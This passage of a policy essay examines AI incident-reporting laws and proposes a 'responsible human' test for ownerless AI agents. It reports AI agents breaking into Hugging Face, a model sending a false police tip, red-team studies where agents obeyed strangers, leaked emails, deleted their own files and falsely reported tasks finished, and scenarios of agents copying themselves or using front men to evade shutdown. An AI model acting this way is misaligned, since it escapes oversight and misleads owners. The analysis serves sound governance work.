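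On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. California's SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents involving models below that threshold but does not require it. If one of these Claude models escaped everyone's control and then caused a death, Anthropic would not have to report it under SB 53.

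Kaplan added that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have typically been too high, so outsiders who relied on them may have assumed that the law covered models it doesn't. This is a problem for California's Department of Technology, which must recommend updates to the definition each year, starting by January 1, 2027, and must consider whether anyone other than the developer can verify that a model is covered.

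Kaplan's figures concern closed models, but they also matter for open-weight ones. If one developer can reach the frontier with fewer than 10^26 operations, another can match that model a few months later and publish the weights while also staying below the threshold. Some open-weight models may still exceed it, but people applying the law shouldn't assume that a model does because it scores high on tests.

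California can at least lower its threshold through new legislation, and the annual recommendations give it an occasion to do so. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department raise the federal threshold by regulation, but not lower it. The department would also have to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, even though these are a reason to lower the threshold, since they let developers train equally capable models with less compute.

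The 2025 version of RAISE also covered smaller models trained on the outputs of a larger one (knowledge distillation) if they cost more than $5 million in compute. The amendment dropped this provision. The AI Incident Reporting Act would have the Commerce Department set "capability or other thresholds" within 180 days of enactment. A capability threshold could cover an efficient model that a compute threshold misses, but somebody would have to test the model first, and the department could still choose a bad threshold.

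### Modified models and published weights

A person who alters an open-weight model may be the only one who knows what it can now do. SB 53 requires reports only from frontier developers, defined as those who have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations to train a model. A hobbyist who downloads a frontier model and spends a few hundred dollars removing its safeguards uses far less than that, and so has no duty to report. The original developer must report incidents involving its own models, but it is unclear whether those include a stranger's altered copy.

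The AI Incident Reporting Act addresses this by counting someone who "substantially modifies" a covered model as a developer if, in the Commerce Department's judgment, the modification causes the model to meet a capability threshold. Taken literally, this covers someone who makes a weak model dangerous but may not cover someone who alters a model that was already over the threshold. If the translator had fine-tuned her model on old translations, she would almost certainly have no duties under the bill.

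Duties to keep weights secure also end at publication. In California, a large developer must describe how it protects "unreleased model weights" from theft and tampering, and the federal bill has the same rule for "nonpublic" weights. This limit is sensible, since nobody can steal weights that are free to download. But one of the four kinds of incident in the state laws therefore hardly ever applies to an open-weight model, because "unauthorized modification" of the weights has little meaning when the license lets everyone modify them.

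The stronger duties for open-weight models apply at or before release and don't provide information about what happens to copies of the model afterward. Publishing weights counts as deploying a model under California law, New York law and the FRONTIER Act, so the developer of a frontier model has to publish a report on it by then. The FRONTIER Act also lists "releasing a model weight" as an example of a substantial modification, if the release calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A company that had first offered the model as a service would then have to publish an updated report, with any new assessment, before or when it published the weights.

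### Who has to report, and whether they could know

Both state laws and both federal bills put the duty to report on the developer, and the EU code puts it on the company that signed. For the translator's agent, that is the firm that published the weights, which has never heard of her. The reporting deadline starts only when the developer discovers the incident or has enough facts to form a reasonable belief that one occurred, so it never starts if the developer doesn't find out.

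Learning of an incident is difficult even for a company that runs its own models. Hoefer describes another Anthropic model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October, who complained about the delay. Anthropic had its own records to search, but the developer of an open-weight model has none for copies on other people's servers and would have to learn of an incident from a victim, a journalist or the host.

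Those people can report an incident themselves, because California, New York and the FRONTIER Act all provide for a reporting channel open to the public as well as developers. The hosting company could report an agent whose owner had stopped answering her mail, but it would have no duty to do so, and it would have to explain why the agent qualified as a critical safety incident. Officials must review reports from developers but "may" review those from the public.

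Moving the reporting duty from the developer to the operator would help in many cases, since operators can at least see what their agents are doing. It would not help with the translator's agent, because only the translator knows enough to report it and she is absent.

New York's amended RAISE Act comes closest to covering operators. It applies to frontier models "operating in whole or in part" in the state, which would include a copy on a rented server in Buffalo. One clause allows penalties against "any person" who operates a large frontier model there without a current disclosure statement. But the act requires these statements only from frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the clause probably doesn't affect anyone else.

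The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department issue an emergency order suspending the development, deployment or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. By default, the order would also cover altered versions of the model, including fine-tuned, compressed and merged ones. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows of the order and acts together with them. An independent operator who downloaded the weights last year is not acting together with the developer, so the order could stop a company from distributing a dangerous model but would leave copies like the translator's running.

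The same bill would bar states from imposing new incident-reporting duties on developers, which would put the reporting rules in California and New York in doubt. States could still regulate the people who use or deploy AI systems, so a state could require every operator to keep a named person in charge of a running agent and decide what should happen when that person disappears.

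## Choosing between lack of authorization and lack of a responsible human

A state that required a named person behind every running agent would be treating the lack of one as a danger in itself. None of the incident laws and bills above clearly does this. Whether a law should, and whether lack of a responsible human should replace lack of authorization as the harm endpoint, depends on which agents each definition would cover.

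### Three candidate endpoints

An agent reaches the authorization endpoint when it runs or acts without permission from someone entitled to give it. In the usual version, the permission must come from the developer. A broader version also counts missing permission from the operator, the host or the owner of a system the agent enters.

An agent reaches the responsible-human endpoint when no identifiable person or organization knows it is running, can stop it and is accountable for what it does. In *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, Cowen and Pearson similarly call an agent "untethered" if there is no "meaningful or actionable way" to trace its actions to a legally accountable person or institution. They point out that this can happen because the agent's creator dies, someone releases it deliberately, or it belongs to a shell company with no assets. Their test is about tracing, usually after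 something has gone wrong, whereas a responsible human must also be able to stop the agent now. The translator's hosting account is in her name, so an investigator might trace the agent to her within a day, but she isn't there to stop it.

The remaining candidate, the control endpoint, is that the agent operates outside anyone's control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that regaining control must be "extremely costly or impossible". The 2025 edition, as Barrett and colleagues quote it, required only that there be "no clear path to regaining control". Suppose nobody knows how to stop an agent until an engineer notices, a week later, that closing one account would do it. During that week there was no clear path, but regaining control turned out to be easy, so the newer wording would probably exclude the case.

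*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) announced a brief on the Hugging Face break-in, written by 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly. It defines loss of control more broadly than the safety report, requiring only that humans "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous AI system, even if they could easily regain control. The July break-in arguably meets this definition, because OpenAI failed to constrain its agents for days, but it does not meet the safety report's, because OpenAI could stop them once it understood what was happening.

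*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) compared definitions from several organizations and found them too different to yield a common one. Some refer to oversight instead of control. The evaluation group METR, for example, uses the phrase "beyond human oversight". This is closer to defining loss of control as the lack of a responsible human, since nobody has overseen the translator's agent since she left, although the host could still shut it down. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) objects that existing accounts never define control, and adds that humans can lose control without an AI gaining it. The paper is about disruption by AI, but this point also applies to the translator's agent, which gained no control when she left.

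A responsible human can, by definition, stop the agent, so an agent outside anyone's control cannot have one. But an agent that nobody is accountable for may still be under someone's control, because its host can often stop it. The responsible-human endpoint therefore includes every case in the control endpoint, and an agent usually reaches the responsible-human endpoint much earlier.

### Four cases

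An agent may or may not be authorized, and may or may not have a responsible human, which gives four combinations. In this table, "authorized" means that the developer, the operator, the host and the owners of the systems the agent uses have all given permission, and none has withdrawn it.

| | Someone is responsible | Nobody is responsible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Authorized | Ordinary use: the translator runs her agent and checks on it | Abandonment: she vanishes and the agent carries on |
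| Not authorized | Crime: a swindler runs an agent on computers he has broken into | Escape: an agent copies itself to a server that nobody gave it, and nobody directs it |

The swindler counts as a responsible human because he knows the agent is running, can stop it and can go to prison for what it does. "Responsible" here does not describe his character. If the police cannot identify him, the classification becomes doubtful, which is one reason the criteria for responsibility need careful wording.

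| Case | Developer's authorization missing | Anyone's authorization missing | No responsible human | Outside anyone's control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary use | No | No | No | No |
| Abandonment | No | No | Yes | No, because the host can shut it down |
| Crime | Only if the license forbids it | Yes | No | No, because the swindler controls it |
| Escape | Depends on the license | Yes | Yes | Only if stopping it is extremely costly or impossible |

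If the model has an MIT license, the developer has given authorization in the first three cases and possibly in the fourth. The license gives permission to "any person", so a lawyer could argue that an escaped agent running itself has no license because it isn't a person. It would be odd for a definition of harm to depend on that argument. The broader authorization endpoint works much better, but it still doesn't cover abandonment.

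The July break-in is in the same category as the swindler's agent. OpenAI's agents lacked permission, but OpenAI knew the tests were running, could stop them and had to answer for them afterward, so the break-in would not count under the responsible-human endpoint.

### What goes wrong when nobody is responsible

Suppose a pharmacist spots the mistranslated dosage on the medicine leaflet described earlier. If the translator is still there, she reads the complaint, corrects the file, warns other customers who may have the same error and pays for any damage. If she has gone, the complaint goes to the agent. It may well apologize and send a corrected leaflet, since language models are good at that. But nobody checks last month's leaflets, decides whether the agent should stop handling medical texts, or compensates a patient the leaflet has already hurt.

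All of this would be equally true if the model had a different developer or license, which is the main attraction of the responsible-human endpoint for open-weight models. It depends on the people around a particular running agent, who can still control it after the developer has given up control.

Existing institutions rely heavily on there being a responsible human. According to *The Accountability Horizon* (2026), every accountability framework from Roman tort law to the EU's AI Act assumes at least one identifiable party who was involved enough, and knew enough, to bear responsibility. Similarly, Hu and Fangting (2026) say in *Agent Inheritance Protocol* that the tools for governing AI agents, including logging, oversight, incident response and liability, all depend on a human who funds the agent, sets its objective and answers for the consequences.

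Deliberate release is a stronger argument for the shift than an accidental death. The AI policy writer Dean Ball reports in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, that he has met people, some of them well-resourced, who intend to release swarms of self-sovereign agents. Some see it as performance art, and others are convinced that computation can never be unsafe. Someone who did this with an MIT-licensed model and a prepaid server might have everyone's permission, because the operator would have told the agents to carry on without a human operator. Even under the broad authorization endpoint, the agents would not count as out of control until one of them trespassed somewhere.

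A lawyer may reply that someone is always legally answerable. If the translator has died, an executor would normally take charge of her accounts and debts, and if she has only moved abroad, she can still be sued. *The Phantom Agent* makes the related argument that existing rules for attributing conduct, including those for electronic contracts and corporations, already serve the practical purposes for which some people want AI to have legal personhood.

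In an abstract published in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan of George Mason University's Mercatus Center applies agency law, products liability, enterprise liability, negligence and strict liability to three groups of agents: those that one firm both builds and deploys, those with a separate but known developer and deployer, and those with no identifiable developer or deployer. All five fail for the third group because there is no one to bear the responsibility. Werbach, in *Agents, Inc*, also concludes that tort, contract and agency law cannot close this gap alone.

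The translator's agent has a known deployer, since her name is on the hosting account. The lawyer may therefore be right about her, and a court could well hold her or her estate liable. But the ruling would come after someone was hurt, and an executor can't stop a program he has never heard of. The objection weakens the claim that nobody would pay, but not the claim that nobody is correcting the agent in the meantime.

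A court might be able to compensate victims without finding a responsible person. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its servers, outlives its owner and causes harm years later, and they compare it to a ship. Shipowners are often far away or hidden behind shell companies, so maritime law lets a court arrest the ship and sell it to pay a judgment. A court could likewise seize an agent's operating funds.

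This works only if there is enough to seize. A ship is usually worth a lot, while the translator's agent might have a few hundred dollars left after paying its host. Money is also a poor remedy for some harms. As Cowen and Pearson point out, an agent that publishes a client's psychiatric records cannot pay to make them private again.

Argentina's government supports companies run by AI agents, but its bill still relies on people. According to The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026), the draft the government submitted in May would allow a company with no human shareholders. Even the most autonomous kind would need a human legal representative, and a human promoter would have unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objects that removing an accountable human from a company's decisions creates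 the liability gap that company law exists to prevent. President Javier Milei replies that a legal category would give regulators a named structure to act against. The government seems to concede part of Harari's point, since its draft also makes a human promoter liable.

### Malicious owners and owners in name only

An agent with a responsible human may still be very dangerous, as the swindler's is. A defender of the responsible-human endpoint can answer that the law has long dealt with swindlers. The police can arrest this one, and a court can order him to repay his victims. A definition of loss of control doesn't have to cover every crime committed with AI. This is a reasonable answer, but arresting the swindler can leave the agent without a responsible human. If he refuses to give up his passwords and can't reach the agent from prison, it may go on cheating people with nobody able to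 direct it.

Identifying a responsible human has a different limitation when owners are honest. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, use the term "thin" identification for tying each of an AI's actions to a human. They consider this essential but insufficient, because agents make countless decisions that no human reviews and sometimes pursue goals their owners don't share. They would therefore also apply legal incentives directly to the agents, through companies that AIs run and identifiable humans own. Their diagnosis fits the July break-in, when OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face even though everyone could eventually see that OpenAI was responsible.

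A rule that requires an owner also gives people a reason to supply a fake one. Cowen and Pearson suggest that an agent could pay someone to open accounts for it and act as its legal and financial shield. *The Responsibility Anchor* (He, 2026) calls this kind of failure "nominal responsibility".

In a piece of design fiction, Hu and Fangting imagine a technical standard from 2035 that requires every agent on a blockchain to have a human owner and a designated heir, then describe attacks on it. In the last attack, an agent hires people to pass the identity checks and names its own digital wallet as heir. When the real owner dies, ownership passes to that wallet, so the agent owns itself. The paperwork is in order, but the registered owner is only a front for the agent.

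In *Operation Chokepoint for AI Agents*, Broughel thinks this problem is not specific to AI, although AI could make it much worse. Banks must document who owns each account, and some customers evade this with false identities or shell companies, but nobody concludes that banks should stop asking. Broughel thinks a rule should be judged by whether it improves behavior at the margin.

That is persuasive for a law meant to make ordinary operators more careful. It is less reassuring for a threat model, because the few agents hiding behind front men probably include some of the most important ones to count. Still, a front man who doesn't know what the agent is doing, or can't stop it, is not a responsible human under the definition. This is hard to prove, so the criteria have to be based on what the named person can actually do.

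### Whether an ownerless agent is harmful

The translator's agent might make no serious mistakes for a year after she leaves. Customers would get decent translations and the host would be paid, yet the arrangement would count as a harm the whole time under the responsible-human endpoint. This is a real objection to the endpoint, and Ball generalizes it by distinguishing self-sovereign agents from rogue ones.

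Ball uses the July break-in as his example. The agents entered Hugging Face's network without any human's knowledge or approval, so they were rogue. They were not self-sovereign, because their weights stayed on OpenAI's computers, where somebody could have cut the power as a last resort, and they didn't copy those weights or look for other machines to run on. Conversely, an agent that paid for its own computing, ran in so many places that nobody could unplug it, and spent its time on honest work would be self-sovereign without being rogue. Ball expects many self-sovereign agents to turn to crime because it can pay well, but he is very unsure how many.

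"Self-sovereign" doesn't quite mean "ownerless" either. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) requires that the agent can move or copy itself, so that no single party can easily shut it down. The translator's agent fails that condition because it runs on one rented server. An agent can also be hard to stop without being especially clever. *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) describes agents whose decentralized infrastructure prevents people from overriding them.

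| Agent | Rogue? | Ownerless? | Self-sovereign? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's agents in July | Yes | No | No |
| The translator's agent after she leaves | No | Yes | No |
| A deliberately released agent that copies itself between hosts and does honest work | No | Yes | Yes |

Ball concludes that a full ban on self-sovereign agents would probably be a mistake, but he would want every agent to carry a persistent identifier. He would also restrict some of what they may do. For example, perhaps only agents connected to a responsible human should be allowed to drive a bulldozer, even if other agents are capable of it. So he sees the lack of a responsible human as a reason for caution, even when the agent has done nothing wrong.

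Hu and Fangting counter that ownerless operation is dangerous however well the agent behaved at the start. No set of instructions covers every situation, so an owner keeps filling the gaps and correcting the agent when it drifts from its purpose. When the owner dies, both stop, and small deviations can build up. The agent's memory grows, people replace the underlying model with newer versions, and customers and adversaries keep influencing its behavior. Eventually the owner's objective no longer describes what the agent does, and the only behavior that survives is what earns enough to cover the agent's running costs.

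Qu and colleagues explain how this could lead to crime. An agent that adjusts its methods to earn more may find that illegal work pays better, even if its operator launched it for a harmless purpose. Cowen and Pearson worry that in a population of agents that can hold wealth, the ones that pursue money most strongly may end up with most of it.

Hu and Fangting call ownerless agents "feral" and compare them to domestic animals that have gone wild. Free-ranging cats kill an estimated 1.3 to 4.0 billion birds a year in the United States simply by hunting as healthy cats do. Feral animals have no owner to answer for the damage they do. The comparison is useful because many definitions of loss of control are based on a malfunction or an escape, and an abandoned agent may cause damage without either.

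The evidence for drift is thin, however. Hu and Fangting's main real example is Spore.fun, a project launched in 2024 in which agents with their own wallets issued crypto tokens and bred successors, whose behavior diverged. Selection can act on a population that reproduces and varies. The translator's agent is a single program with fixed weights. It can rewrite its notes, but it has no offspring for market selection to act on, so it seems unlikely to slide into crime. Qu and colleagues also think that good alignment can make such a slide much less likely, though they don't expect it to remove the risk.

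A more mundane danger exists even if the agent doesn't drift, because its instructions stay the same while the world changes. A regulator might revise the rules for medicine labels, a criminal might take over a customer's email account, or the server might need a security update. The translator would have dealt with these problems, and now nobody does. For a lone abandoned agent, this is a better reason to worry than evolution toward crime, and it applies even to an agent of very modest ability.

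Ownerless operation is a hazard rather than a loss, in the terms Barrett and colleagues take from safety engineering. Ball is right that an ownerless agent may never hurt anyone, but if it starts to, nobody will correct it, as Hu and Fangting point out. A hazard can still serve as an early endpoint, as long as nobody mistakes a count of ownerless agents for a count of injuries.

### Replacing the old endpoint or keeping both

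Keeping authorization as the only endpoint takes the least work. Licenses, contracts and access rules are written down, and an investigator can usually read them without finding the operator. But for downloaded weights, the developer's permission barely helps determine whether an agent is out of control, and even the broader version of this endpoint misses both abandonment and deliberate release.

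Replacing lack of authorization with lack of a responsible human as the criterion would fix this, but it would exclude the July break-in. That incident led a UN panel to warn that three conditions for losing control had come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. An endpoint for loss of control that excludes the break-in is hard to defend. The criterion would also exclude the swindler's agent, though criminal law covers that case.

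The replacement would also be harder to apply, because someone would have to establish what a particular person knows and can do, possibly without knowing who that person is. It would bring in many trivial cases too. According to Cowen and Pearson, thousands of people have already set OpenClaw agents running. If one in ten forgets about theirs, there are hundreds of ownerless agents, most of them probably doing harmless tasks such as sorting an inbox.

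Asking separately whose permission is missing and who is responsible avoids these gaps. In July, permission from OpenAI and Hugging Face was missing, and OpenAI was responsible. The translator's agent isn't missing anyone's permission, but nobody is responsible for it. Together, the two answers describe each case more fully than the phrase "loss of control" does.

This choice also has drawbacks. Investigators have to gather two kinds of evidence, and the results are harder to compare with older incident counts. A law with a reporting deadline also has to combine the two answers into a single test for when the deadline starts. If the test requires both a lack of authorization and the lack of a responsible human, it covers only the escaped agent and misses the July break-in and the translator's agent. If either is enough, it covers every case in the table, including the forgotten inbox sorters,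 except ordinary use.

On balance, it seems better to keep both criteria and to let either one suffice for a threat model or an internal incident log, where an extra entry does little harm. A law with penalties would need a further condition to exclude trivial cases. The control endpoint can help with that because it measures how hard it would be to regain control, which is a better guide to how serious a case is than to whether it counts as one.

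Some drafters can include only one test. A developer writing a policy for models it hosts should probably use the authorization test, since the developer sets the limits and can see when an agent breaks them. A legislature writing about agents that run on downloaded weights would do better to ask whether anyone is responsible for the agent, and rely on criminal law to deal with a swindler who runs one.

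## Writing a test for whether someone is responsible

A law that depends on whether anyone is responsible for an agent needs a test that an investigator or a judge can apply. The definition of a responsible human has four conditions: identity, knowledge, power to stop and answerability. Any of these can look satisfied on paper when it isn't, or lapse without any change in what the agent does.

### The four conditions

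| Condition | What satisfies it | What only appears to | How it lapses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identity | A real person, or an organization with a named person in charge of the agent, whom a complaint can reach | A display name in a chat, a digital wallet, a mailbox that only the agent reads | The person dies, changes jobs or stops using the address |
| Knowledge | The person knows that this agent is running and what it has permission to do | An entry in an inventory nobody reads, a monthly charge on a company card | The person forgets, or a new manager never hears of it |
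| Power to stop | A working login to the server or hosting account, which the person has tried | A legal right to stop the agent, or a "stop" message that works only if the agent obeys | A password expires, or the agent moves to another machine |
| Answerability | The person has to respond to complaints, correct mistakes and face legal consequences | A shell company with no assets, a paid front man | The company dissolves, or the person moves beyond the courts' reach |

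The identity condition doesn't require operators to publish their names. The translator's customers may know only the name of her business, as long as the host's or payment company's records lead to her.

The knowledge condition is harder to set. If an operator had to know about every action, almost every persistent agent would fail the test, since people set up such agents to avoid watching them. But it is not enough for an operator to remember once starting the agent. A reasonable middle course is to require the operator to know that the agent is running, what its task is and what it can access. The operator also needs a source of information other than the agent, because Shapira and colleagues found that their agents sometimes reported finishing tasks they had not finished. When someone asked one agent to keep an eye on a file, it started two background scripts that would run forever and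 said the setup was complete. Its owner could easily have known about the agent without knowing about the scripts.

The concept of "addressability" that Leibo and colleagues develop helps define answerability. Something is addressable if people can identify it, communicate with it and impose consequences on it. Corporations are addressable through registration, designated agents and a physical headquarters. Leibo and colleagues want to make AI agents themselves addressable, possibly with a limited form of legal personality, but a victim also needs to be able to do these three things with the person behind an agent. That person can be answerable for the agent without being at fault for everything it does. If a stranger tricks an agent into doing damage, a court may later blame the stranger, but somebody still has to take the complaint and fix the problem now.

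The same person or organization must meet all four conditions. Otherwise the abandoned agent could nearly pass, because the translator's name is on the hosting account and the host can shut the server down. Within an organization, different people can meet different conditions if they know about each other. For example, an engineer may have the password while a manager handles complaints, as long as the manager knows whom to call.

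### Nadella's emergency brake

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made a similar demand in October 2026. *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) reports his view that an authorized person should always be able to pause or shut down a model in the middle of a task, and that the controls on what a model can reach and do should sit outside the model. He applies this to both open-weight and closed models, and adds that a provider's assurances don't relieve a company of responsibility for the models it deploys. This suits downloaded weights well, because the company deploying them can carry out that responsibility.

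Nadella's demand is stricter than the power-to-stop condition needs to be for a freelancer. Requiring that an agent can "always" be stopped "mid-task" is reasonable for a bank with staff on call around the clock. The translator checks her agent once a week and can't stop it while she sleeps, but it would be odd to say that it has no owner during those hours.

An emergency brake also isn't enough, since somebody has to know when to use it. Nadella covers part of this with other principles, such as tamper-proof records of what a model does and prompt disclosure to people affected by a failure. He is writing for companies, which can replace an authorized person who leaves, but a freelancer's agent has no replacement operator unless she arranges one.

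Any version of the test should require outside controls, as he insists. An operator who can stop an agent only by asking it to stop depends on the agent to recognize her and obey, and the evidence on whether agents do so is discouraging.

### Owned agents that obeyed other people

The six agents that Shapira and colleagues built in February 2026 all had designated owners. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents by chat and email and tried to find weaknesses. Many requests came from people with no authority over the agent, and the agents often complied.

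| What someone other than the owner did | What the agent did |
| --- | --- |
| Asked it to keep a secret, then pressed it to delete the email containing the secret | Wiped its own email setup, although the email survived on the provider's server |
| Claimed to be in a hurry and asked for a list of recent emails | Handed over 124 records, then the text of nine emails unrelated to the person asking |
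| Told two agents to keep replying to each other | Both kept talking for at least nine days |
| Took the owner's display name and opened a new private chat | Deleted its memory and instruction files and reassigned administrative access |
| Persuaded it to follow a "constitution" in a document that he could edit | Tried to get other agents to shut down and removed people from the chat server |

The researcher first tried the impersonation by changing his display name in the original chat, but the agent noticed that his account number was the same and refused. In a new private chat, the agent had no record of its earlier suspicion and accepted the name. The underlying problem is that a language model receives its owner's instructions, a stranger's message and the contents of a document as one stream of text, and has no reliable way to check which of them carries authority.

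The owners kept some control. One researcher used an agent's real breach of the privacy of several people in the laboratory to pressure it to leave the chat server. After more than an hour, the owner told the agent to stay, and it complied at once. Another time, an owner panicked and took down one of two agents, believing they were stuck in an endless loop, when in fact a person had been prompting them all along.

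So a named owner can have the power to stop an agent without directing it. Strangers directed these agents until an owner noticed, which took more than a week in the nine-day conversation. By the four conditions, the agents had responsible humans throughout, but their owners hadn't permitted what they did, so they fall under the authorization endpoint rather than the responsible-human endpoint.

None of this shows how often owned agents obey strangers. Shapira and colleagues say they weren't trying to estimate failure rates, and they didn't document every failed attempt. Several researchers tried to impersonate an owner before one succeeded. The participants were experts, and the team had encouraged them to break things. The setup was also unusually exposed. Shapira and colleagues say they didn't follow the security recommendations for OpenClaw, whose makers don't intend it for several users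 and advise against letting untrusted parties message an agent directly. Most owners probably face fewer attacks, though some will face more persistent ones.

The refusals don't establish frequency either. Agents rejected fake administrator commands in more than 14 variations and would not forge an email sender's address, but other wordings or newer models might produce different results. The study does show that putting an owner's name in an agent's files doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow that owner, since one example is enough to establish this.

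### Owners who die, lose access or drift apart

When the translator dies, all four conditions fail at once. Her executor or an heir she has named becomes the responsible human only after learning of the agent, getting into the hosting account and accepting that complaints now come to them. A will that mentions the agent helps only if someone reads it and can find the password.

Hu and Fangting's fictional inheritance standard sets out detailed rules for what happens to an agent when its owner dies or loses the keys, or when a collective can no longer gather enough votes to act. After a death, the designated heir has a limited time to claim the agent. If the heir doesn't, verified humans vote on a new owner, and if too few vote, the agent passes to a community-governed commons.

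In the story, attackers then buy false reports of a living woman's death, and her agents have a new owner before she finds out. Others suppress reports of real deaths so that agents keep earning money for whoever holds the old keys. The designers respond by delaying all transfers and giving the supposedly dead person time to object. Likewise, in a real definition, death should end an owner's status immediately, but a report of death shouldn't immediately give someone else control.

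Hu and Fangting based part of the fiction on ERC-7878, a real 2025 proposal for the Ethereum blockchain. It would let the owner of digital tokens write a will and appoint executors, who could transfer the tokens after announcing the death and waiting a set period. Unlike a token, an agent keeps acting during that wait, so whoever handles the estate should be able to pause it before anyone settles who inherits it.

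An owner who loses her password still knows about the agent and takes responsibility for it, but she can't stop it. On a rented server, she may be locked out for only a few days, because the host can check her identity and restore her access. Asking the agent for help may not work. In one of the experiments, a researcher emailed two agents and falsely claimed to be their real owner, locked out by an impostor. Both were right not to believe him, but they also rejected every alternative proof he offered, so they would have refused a real owner too. On some blockchain systems, special hardware seals an agent's keys so that even the person who deployed it can't extract them, and there may be no host who can restore a locked-out owner's access.

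Some online collectives make decisions through votes that software counts and carries out. If so many members lose interest that turnout falls below the minimum, nobody can change the agent's instructions. Former members might still be legally liable, depending on how the collective was set up. But if nobody can act for the collective, it can't stop the agent, so it fails the test unless a member still has a working login and takes responsibility for handling complaints.

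A company with no one assigned to an agent has the opposite problem. It has a legal address, money to pay damages and administrators who could shut down any of its servers, but nobody there knows that the agent exists. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) describes a version of this in which an employee builds an AI on a startup's server and leaves, and the AI later creates another one that nobody can trace. Fagan would treat the startup as the owner because only its staff could reach that server. That seems right as property law, but the agent has no responsible human until someone at the startup finds it. This is also the easiest case to fix, since the company only has to find the agent and put somebody in charge.

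Several operators who share an agent pass the test if at least one of them meets all four conditions. Suppose instead that the translator has the password, one partner reads the complaints and another pays the bill. They pass as an organization if they have agreed on these roles and can reach one another, but fail if each assumes that another is watching the agent and none of them is. They could easily prevent this by naming a lead and a deputy.

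### Agents that create other agents

In Fagan's main example, a company called Parent, Inc. builds Orphan AI, a tool that searches patents for gaps between existing inventions, drafts new patents to fill them and markets licenses. Parent has also told it to generate profit. Without Parent's knowledge, Orphan AI uses some of its discoveries to set up a separate company, Orphan, Inc., which sells medical diagnostic software and keeps the money. Current law probably wouldn't let an AI set up such a company, so Fagan supposes that the law has changed.

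Tyler Cowen has suggested that nobody owns an agent that another agent creates without a human's instruction. Fagan disagrees. He applies accession, the principle that whoever owns a cow also owns its calf, and concludes that Parent owns Orphan, Inc. and its output. He argues that otherwise companies would invest less in building such tools, and people could avoid tax by letting unowned agents do the work. He also says courts could hold Parent strictly liable for the harm that Orphan, Inc. does, even if Parent could not have foreseen it.

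Parent therefore meets the identity condition and may well be answerable. But it doesn't know that Orphan, Inc. exists, so it can't shut Orphan, Inc. down. Orphan, Inc. has an owner in property law but no responsible human, so for the purposes of loss of control it is an ownerless agent. The test has to apply to each copy or offspring separately. Otherwise, an operator who carefully watched one agent would count as responsible for a thousand copies she had never heard of.

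Fagan's rules for untraceable agents also suggest how an ownerless agent could acquire a responsible human. He would usually give an agent on a private server to the server's owner. He would give one in a public cloud to whoever first gains decrypted access and takes custody, because a cloud company does not control an agent merely by renting out the computer. Laws and contracts that forbid breaking into accounts would have to change first. Requiring real access is a good rule because it keeps people from becoming owners of agents they can't operate or stop.

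### How long an owner may be out of contact

An operator can be ill, on a flight or out of phone range without abandoning the agent, so the test needs a grace period. Fagan collects some precedents from property and company law. Under a model law for US states, a limited liability company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members, though he thinks its founders could agree otherwise. New York allows 180 days or another period that the founders choose. If a captured wild animal escapes, its captor keeps ownership only by recapturing it within a short time. A restaurant that finds a customer's wallet must hold it for a reasonable period before claiming it.

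These rules settle who gets a piece of property, and most of that property does nothing while people wait. But the translator's agent starts every half hour, so it would run 4,320 times in 90 days. The time limit for an agent should depend on how much damage it could do before somebody noticed and how soon its operator would normally check on it.

For an agent like the translator's, 14 days seems about right. That lets her miss one weekly check, though the agent would run 672 times in that period. Someone could reasonably defend a week or a month instead. An agent that controls a large trading account should have a limit of hours, so in practice its operator needs a deputy.

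A regular check-in makes the limit easier to apply. The host could ask the operator every two weeks to confirm that she is still in charge, and pause the server if she doesn't reply. The request has to go somewhere the agent can't answer it, which rules out the mailbox it manages for her. Even then, a reply shows only that somebody has access to an account. Asking the operator to log in and restart the agent would also confirm that she can stop it.

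### A sample definition

The following wording puts these choices together.

> A responsible human for an agent is a party, either a person or an organization acting through named people, that meets all four of these conditions: (1) people with a complaint, or officials using records they can lawfully obtain, can identify and contact the party; (2) the party knows that the agent is running and what it has permission to do; (3) the party can stop the agent without its cooperation; and (4) the party has to respond to complaints about the agent and bears legal consequences for what it does. An agent is ownerless while nobody meets all four conditions. A lapse of up to 14 days does not count if the same party or a successor then meets them all. The operator, the host or the law may set a shorter limit. If nobody meets the conditions within the limit, the agent has been ownerless since the lapse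 began. Each copy of an agent, and each agent that an agent creates, counts separately.

| Case | What fails | Ownerless? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The translator checks her agent once a week | Nothing | No |
| She hikes for ten days without a phone signal | Power to stop | No, because she returns within the limit |
| She dies, and nobody learns of the agent | Everything | Yes, from the day of her death |
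| She loses her password, and the host restores her access in three days | Power to stop | No |
| A collective stops voting, and no member can log in | Power to stop | Yes |
| An engineer leaves, and her company assigns nobody | Knowledge | Yes, from the day she left, if nobody takes over within the limit |
| Three partners each assume that another is watching | Knowledge | Yes, once the limit has passed |
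| Orphan AI secretly creates Orphan, Inc. | Knowledge and power to stop | Yes, until Parent finds it and gains access |
| An agent with an attentive owner obeys a stranger | Nothing | No, but it acted without its owner's permission |
| A front man signs the papers but can't stop the agent | Power to stop | Yes, unless somebody behind him meets all four conditions |
| A swindler hides so well that no records lead to him | Identity and answerability | Yes, although he controls the agent |

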